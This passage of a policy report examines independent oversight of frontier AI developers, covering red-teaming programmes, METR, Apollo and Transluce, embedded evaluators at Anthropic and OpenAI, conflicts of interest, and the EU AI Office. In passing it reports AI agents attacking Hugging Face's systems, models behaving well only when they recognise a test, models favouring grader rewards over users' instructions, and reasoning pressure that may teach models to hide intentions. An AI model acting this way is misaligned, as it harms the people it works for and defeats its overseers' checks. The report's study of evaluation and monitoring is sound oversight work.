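In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Burns was removed at around that time. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

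In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. With an informal arrangement, Congress may not be able to tell whether the centre's acting director or someone at the White House dropped a critical finding. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross was among those who had already told the centre to stop publishing.

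Supporters of the move argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June strengthen their case. The centre had skilled staff and some formal distance from the White House, but hardly anyone listened to it when the government made its most important decision about AI models. Advisers who work near the president might at least be present for the next such decision.

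Britain's experience partly supports them too. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and the institute works closely with other government bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence than the American centre, although neither has regulatory powers. But the British institute has also kept publishing documents, including its leaders' open letter to the prime minister. Working closely with political leaders seems less dangerous when staff can still tell the public what they have found.

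The American arrangement would be easier to defend if the White House let the centre resume its reports on American models and asked Congress for a larger budget.

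## Red-teaming programmes and independent testers

Private testers were examining frontier models before either government institute existed. Developers brought them in for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. At first the developers decided who took part, what the testers saw and what they could say afterwards.

### The first outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. OpenAI chose them for their research or professional experience. It acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-4 that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choices probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried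 about. The Financial Times reported that most of the testers earned about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work over several months.

OpenAI also approached a small team at the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, had recently left OpenAI. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she said the team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to ask permission before publishing any research based on the tests. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

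In September 2023 OpenAI set up a standing Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply, even without AI experience, and OpenAI wanted linguists, psychologists, child-safety specialists and people from many other fields. It called on the members it selected when a project needed their skills, sometimes for only a few hours a year, and paid them for each project. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned them that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely.

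The month before, about 2,200 people had tried to make models from eight companies misbehave in a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants queued for a laptop and had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a list. They were unpaid, though the best won prizes. The organisers, a volunteer group and two non-profits with White House support, published the overall findings in 2024. An open event avoids the bias that arises when developers choose their own testers, but 50 minutes is too short for most serious investigations.

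### Which jobs these programmes can fill

Red-teaming programmes can draw on people whom a developer would rarely employ full time. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen or only sounds expert. A linguist can test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Neither needs to know how the developer trains its models, and few such specialists are likely to own its shares or want a career there. The pool of people qualified for this part of an overseer's work is therefore much larger than the pool of insiders.

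Other parts of the work are harder to give to outside specialists. A red-teamer usually sees one model, for a short time, through an interface the developer provides. That is enough to find a fault, but it does not show whether the company's monitoring covers its internal AI agents or whether its safety case leaves something out. Barnes told Filan that there should be people outside the companies who can look at a developer's tests and say whether they show that a model is safe, and if not, what would. Making that judgement takes broad knowledge of how evaluations go wrong.

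Some tests also require experts whom the developers compete to hire. According to Barnes, a test task is easy to build and check if ordinary contractors can do it, but few people can try out a task that only a top machine-learning engineer can do. Even their results can be misleading. An Anthropic engineer scored nothing on one task after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. An overseer that wants to know whether a model can do AI research therefore needs people with much the same skills as the developers' staff.

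A wider pool also needs vetting, since some red-teamers work with weakened safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking and logging of harmful biological content. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. It later used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Background checks that would keep out someone with bad intentions also make it slower to hire a biologist for ten hours' work.

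### METR's origins

Barnes's team became the best-known independent evaluator of frontier models. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave the Alignment Research Center, and in December it took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

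Barnes had the usual difficulties of an insider who becomes an overseer. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 with equity she could sell only when the company arranged a sale. She made a legally binding pledge to give 80 percent of it to charity and had sold all of it by the end of 2023, so she probably still held some when her team tested GPT-4. The pledge removed most of her personal gain, but Ian Hogarth's arrangement with the British government was more complete. It fixed the price of his shares on the day he started.

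Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, and she was not allowed to mention the agreement. She told Filan that she understood it to permit true and reasonable criticism, and that she had more or less forgotten it. Her confidentiality obligations already covered private information, so the agreement mattered only for comments on public facts. But she has also written that she and many other researchers have felt unable to share honest criticism of the companies beyond a few trusted people. A new oversight body could ask recruits whether they have signed such an agreement and require a release from it before they start, which would take little effort and exclude hardly anyone.

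### Money and free tokens

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. Its donors include several large foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. That is seven times the American government centre's regular annual budget, although METR may spend the money over several years. Its main constraint is now probably hiring.

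METR accepts free use of the companies' models in the form of tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for use. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile essay by Gyges (2026), points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that METR's supply may be worth millions of dollars. The free supply could make METR dependent on the companies, because losing it could force METR to pay for or abandon research that has nothing to do with the company that cut it off. METR could reduce this risk by buying the tokens for its own research and accepting free ones only for testing the model being evaluated.

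Gyges also objects to some of the donated money. The Alignment Research Center received funding from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof. METR's stated donation rule covers developers' employees and does not mention investors, who may have far more at stake. An investor's influence through two intermediaries is probably weak, but METR could extend the rule to investors or publish the size of such gifts.

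Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the results, takes no separate grants or investments from these companies, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It argues that a healthy evaluation industry needs paying clients, as other industries have. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can. But Enron also paid Arthur Andersen to audit it, and Andersen would have wanted to keep Enron as a client even if none of its fees depended on a particular finding.

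Apollo and METR both depend on developers for future work, Apollo through contracts and METR through invitations, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed in September 2026, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. It rules out payment that depends on findings, but does not rule out all fees.

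### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Kwak worried about this sort of contact between bank regulators and bankers, and METR's rules about money cannot address it.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* gives two examples from 2026 of ties between testers and developers. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who METR said joined the OpenAI Foundation's board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that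 people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. Both points are true, but they describe the staffing problem and don't answer the objection to these ties.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a thought experiment in METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff list every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. This can catch a friendship or a marriage that a form about shareholdings would miss. But METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who have worked among the developers for years may underestimate the loss of trust.

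The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, has a longer written standard. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, so readers could take them into account. The checklist for an earlier METR report covering OpenAI did not mention that a contributor had recently left that company.

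Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule at once, because declaring a past job excludes nobody. Disclosure is not enough when the job is a prospective one, since the studies of patent examiners and nursing-home inspectors suggest that hoping for a job can make people lenient. An evaluator who starts talking to a developer about a job should probably stop assessing that developer until the talks end.

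### Was the shortage in access or in skill?

In 2024 an Anthropic employee argued in a public online discussion that no outside organisation could yet fully audit a developer. Anthropic had promised to seek outside comments on its safety reports and was funding new evaluators. Barnes agreed that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading company at short notice, but she thought companies' reluctance to provide access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. She listed work that would take little of METR's time, such as commenting on a company's safety policy, checking its evaluations against a list of good practices, or placing one METR employee inside the company to observe.

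The developer and the evaluator both had an interest in their answers, since a developer looks better if nobody is qualified to audit it and an evaluator looks better if developers deny it access. They disagreed only about why real oversight was lacking, since Barnes also told Filan that METR was not providing it and that nobody should rely on METR to do so. METR's later work offers a rough test of the two explanations.

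| Assessment | What METR could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before its March 2023 release | An early version of the model | Refuse permission to publish |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2025 | The full report, written answers and one employee interview | Review METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's risk report, March 2026 | A draft and answers to more than two dozen queries | Redact METR's review, or veto it |
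| Four developers, February to March 2026 | Their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI | Redact its own private information, or quietly drop out |

The 2025 review supports Barnes, because a small outside team knew what to ask and needed only permission to ask it. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model under such pressure may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

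METR (2026) did the next review in about three weeks. It rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information, and Anthropic did not use its veto. These reviews were close to what Barnes had suggested in 2024. They required no breakthrough in auditing, so the companies could probably have agreed to them sooner.

But METR's judgement also depended on keeping the companies willing to cooperate. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the need for good working relationships affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions, and the four companies had no right to approve the report.

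Access widened again in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among the things evaluators need. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

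The Anthropic employee's argument looks stronger here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. More documents would not necessarily settle such questions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR told the press in 2026 that it had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.

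Barnes was therefore probably right about 2024, when evaluators had skills that the companies were not letting them use. As companies grant more access, the shortage of skilled evaluators matters more. Limited access also worsens this shortage, because outsiders learn to interpret a developer's internal evidence mainly by seeing it. If companies had granted access two years earlier, more people would be able to do the work now.

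More access also means evaluators hold more secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). It reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

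Academics and hobbyists who test models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, partly because their testing may break a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if the researcher follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension.

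Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection for good-faith research at the time, but they alone decided what counted as good faith. The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion over this, because it could otherwise withdraw the protection from any researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting independent AI testing from the law against bypassing technical controls. It thought researchers' difficulties came mainly from developers' control over their platforms. If so, changing that law would not help much, and researchers need either commitments from developers or a new law requiring developers to allow the testing.

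Protecting testers is of limited use if nobody acts on what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. It asks developers to run disclosure programmes that protect people who report flaws and accept more than conventional security bugs. It also proposes a shared centre to pass reports on to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often appears in others. Software companies have handled security bugs in a similar way for years.

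One objection to open testing is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. For tests involving biological weapons, a developer has good reason to check who someone is before relaxing any safeguard, and a promise to report the results afterwards is not enough. The case for open testing is much stronger for problems such as bias, leaks of private data and false medical advice, where a single test rarely puts anyone in danger.

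Safe harbours could enlarge the pool of qualified people at little expense, because people could learn to evaluate models without first getting a job at a developer or an invitation from one. They would also protect critics whom a developer would not choose for its own programme. But they apply only to models that outsiders can already use. Testing an unreleased model, or checking how a company uses it internally, still requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

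## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

In February 2026, METR began a month-long study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' consent. By November, METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI had arranged to host people from METR and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators can learn how a developer trains and monitors its models without ever being employed by it. They could therefore ease the shortage of qualified outsiders, although the developer decides who comes in and what they see.

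### METR's pilot with four developers

Each company in the pilot gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce while working through a task. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their secrets METR could reveal, it wrote one public report. METR assessed whole companies instead of particular models due for release, so it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

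METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave for any reason and METR would not tell anyone. This probably helped persuade four competitors to try something new. It also means that the four companies named in the public report can't be taken as a fair sample of the industry, because readers can't know whether a fifth started and dropped out.

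The companies could also remove or anonymise private details. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes in response to their comments.

The silent exit was one of the concessions METR made to keep good working relationships. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That was a real loss, because a developer that learns only about its own weaknesses has less reason to fix them quickly. Rees thought INPO's reviews of nuclear plants worked largely because a low ranking embarrassed executives in front of their peers.

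METR's admission is unusual evidence because overseers rarely say publicly how much wanting to be invited back affected their work. The admission does not show that any conclusion was wrong.

### The promises of September 2026

Pressure for closer oversight grew over the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and several researchers and company leaders called for slower AI development generally. But a company that slows down can't easily tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

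In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. He gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other developers. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

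Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving evaluators far less access than Amodei and Altman had offered.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow this for software flaws, because early publication would help attackers. The argument is much weaker when an assessor finds that a company broke its own safety policy, because nobody can exploit that and a delay would mostly spare the company embarrassment.

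### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work under the new arrangement. They can use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic has given them equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (also reported in Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

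Anthropic expects an evaluator to have the expertise to assess what frontier models can do and to know how tests go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. It also expects the evaluator to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

METR clearly has the expertise and takes no money from developers, but its operational independence is harder to claim. Its team at Anthropic relies on the company for computers, desks and every document it reads, and METR also uses free tokens from developers for its other research. Any embedded evaluator would have some of these problems. Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria, so a less scrupulous developer could use the same wording and choose a friendlier team.

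METR published the first results on 5 November, in an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

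Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up a company's research would be useful to its competitors. An assessment of how well the company monitors its agents, for example, might have to leave out less. But readers still had to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR itself found difficult.

Six weeks earlier, METR researcher Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued against this kind of trust. She accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thought they should not also have to trust evaluators' answers to hard scientific questions. She thought evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as possible. One of her reasons was that if a team works inside a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a developer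 can get away with choosing a team that is too friendly. Publishing the evidence would partly make up for the social ties between evaluators and developers, because readers could check the reasoning without knowing about those ties, but Anthropic's redactions removed much of that protection.

METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. METR had read a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data, and an evaluator with only the public version would have found it harder to argue the point. The disagreement was fairly polite and does not show how either side would behave if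 METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a particular subject and its own terms.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Internal tools and systems, close to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
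| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and remarks by employees need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, with records of its training and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
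| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and past results | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and nothing may appear about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | It will publish as the work progresses, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

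Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people working for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also state the questions it could not assess.

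METR's first task concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. METR can choose what to look for, within the limits of the training run and the access agreed with OpenAI. They have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks from early December for an embedded assessment at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to agree, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This condition takes little effort to meet and is useful because readers can see the limits OpenAI set even if the documents stay secret.

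The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will test at least one such model, and developers' most advanced models are often unreleased. If Transluce finds something alarming in one, it can tell OpenAI and the committee that oversees safety there, but not the public.

### Who the assessors may talk to

Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

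Apollo also can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on confirmation is partly reasonable, because an employee may be wrong or may not have all the facts. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to defend. Boeing's engineers had doubts about MCAS that never reached the FAA, partly because most of their contact with the agency went through managers. An OpenAI engineer with a similar worry would have to let the company know before discussing it properly with Apollo, and many people would rather say nothing.

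OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers over accusations that they shared information with METR. A company that can't punish leaks of its secrets will let outsiders see much less. But the dismissals may make other employees wary of talking to evaluators even when they are allowed to. OpenAI and its assessors could reduce this wariness by publishing a rule on what any employee may tell an embedded evaluator without permission, starting with evidence that the company has broken its own safety commitments.

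### Conflicts of interest and disputes

OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Publishing the number of people rejected would discourage this.

The protocols for the whole scheme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Someone who has spent months studying a company's training runs is an obvious recruit for that company and its rivals. Barring evaluators from joining OpenAI would protect the assessment, while barring them from joining a rival would mainly protect OpenAI's secrets. The difference matters because a METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic during the autumn assessment there. Anthropic could have hired that person the day after the report came out unless another agreement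 prevented it.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace. In 2025, Transluce received 6 percent of its revenue from unconditional donations by OpenAI employees and 32 percent from unconditional donations by Anthropic employees, all from their personal wealth, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR refuses such donations. Most of the money Transluce received this way came from people who work for OpenAI's main rival, so if it affects the pilot, it could make Transluce too harsh on OpenAI. The donations would be a bigger concern if Transluce assessed Anthropic.

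Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is the least like an overseer. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's training safer, but the public should not count them as an independent check.

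The four organisations are not entirely independent of one another either. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Two assessors with a shared background may miss the same thing, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. The dispute can then go up to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI's managers, will also receive Transluce's unredacted report, including anything withheld from the public. One committee member, Christiano, is married to a METR investigator. If METR can also bring disputes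 to the committee, he would presumably have to recuse himself from them.

### How strong the criticisms are

Gyges wrote a month before METR's team started at Anthropic, so he was criticising Amodei's proposal, not the final terms. He argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, he compares METR with an accountancy firm, where auditors would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose work they audited. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such a rule.

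His objection about size has since become more serious. Six people are about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to repeat its assessment of several companies. A team of one or two people cannot watch a whole company, but with good access it can check particular safeguards well. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI with similar results, according to METR.

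Gyges's strongest point is that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take away. He finds it so odd to call this a meaningful check that he thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic has since accepted a published disagreement, within three weeks of announcing the scheme, which makes that motive less likely. But his point about power doesn't depend on motive, because a company can sincerely welcome evaluators this year and change its mind under new leaders or when a competitor gets ahead.

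Critics of OpenAI's scheme mostly object that it gives much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed to be properly allowed to talk to employees. Those conversations matter, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing". None of the organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages.

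OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its main safety claims.

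That may be true, but it doesn't answer Von Arx's objection. An overseer has to check claims the company already makes and also discover problems that nobody has mentioned, and access chosen to suit a question works well only for the first. Internal messages would probably be the best single source for discovering problems, although they also contain employees' private conversations and much that is unrelated to safety.

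Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled the White House Accord, a claim he finds plausible, but it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. To him this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

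Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions might prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report could still be useful if it made clear which missing evidence would have settled the question. But OpenAI's customers and regulators might hear only that Apollo had spent four months inside the company and found nothing conclusive.

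### Why evaluators want to see the training

Evaluators have accepted these terms partly because they think the alternative is worse. Apollo argues that outsiders need to assess training runs, and that embedding evaluators is necessary for meaningful external testing. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before then.

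A developer may use a model for its own research and programming well before customers can buy it. If the model undermines the company's safeguards during that time, a test before release comes too late. Finished models are also getting harder to test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, so a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In another joint study, models increasingly put what their grader seemed to reward ahead of users' instructions during reinforcement learning. An evaluator who can compare versions saved during training can see such a tendency grow, but one who gets only the final version may not be able to tell where it came from.

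The training records can also show what a company rewarded. In 2025, METR's question about pressure on a model's written reasoning led Anthropic to correct its account. An outsider would have struggled to settle that question by testing the model.

This is a good argument for access to training, but it doesn't justify every restriction attached to that access. OpenAI could let Apollo study a training run without approving which employees it talks to. An evaluator negotiating alone would struggle to insist on this, because the company can turn to another organisation. Evaluators would do better to agree on minimum terms in advance, as the AI Evaluator Forum tried to do with its open letter in September.

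Embedding evaluators may also slowly increase the number of qualified people. Six staff from METR and six from Apollo are learning to read internal evidence that few outsiders have seen. If they later train others or join a public regulator, the benefit will outlast the pilots, but they could just as easily join the developers.

### Bank examiners without the law

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Both groups work in the company's offices, read its internal reports and get to know the people they assess. But a bank has to answer an examiner's questions, and its regulator can order it to fix a problem and penalise it if it refuses, whereas METR and Transluce can only make requests. If Anthropic disagrees with METR about whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic decides what happens next.

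Embedded evaluators can tell the public what they find, a power bank examiners lack. Examiners' grades and orders to banks stay confidential, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic's research came out within weeks. Publishing gave METR considerable influence for a private body with no legal authority. According to NPR, the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

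Legal power would not be enough by itself. The New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs had ample authority and still dropped the matter of the Santander clause. But at Peach Bottom, years of criticism from INPO achieved little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Embedded evaluators are in INPO's position, and no American regulator can yet order a company to act on their findings.

The companies could adopt some safeguards without waiting for a law. They could guarantee evaluators access for a fixed period of at least a year, so that a critical report would not put that access at risk, and promise to explain publicly if they end it early. They could also rotate evaluators, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate lead examiners, though this would be difficult now because METR and Apollo have so few people.

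None of this would remove an evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with its host. Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence has no remedy for a developer that uses the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company over access for the next assessment.

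## Bodies with legal powers: the European AI Office and the American proposals

METR and Apollo can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, but the European AI Office can demand access. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes every frontier model. The Commission can require documents from a developer, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

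The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not this date.

### Staffing the European AI Office

When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. The office has recruited technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's standard pay scales, which it can't raise to match an offer from a developer. Unlike Britain's institute, the office normally requires applicants to be EU citizens. Most frontier developers are American, so this requirement probably excludes more of their staff than any conflict-of-interest rule would.

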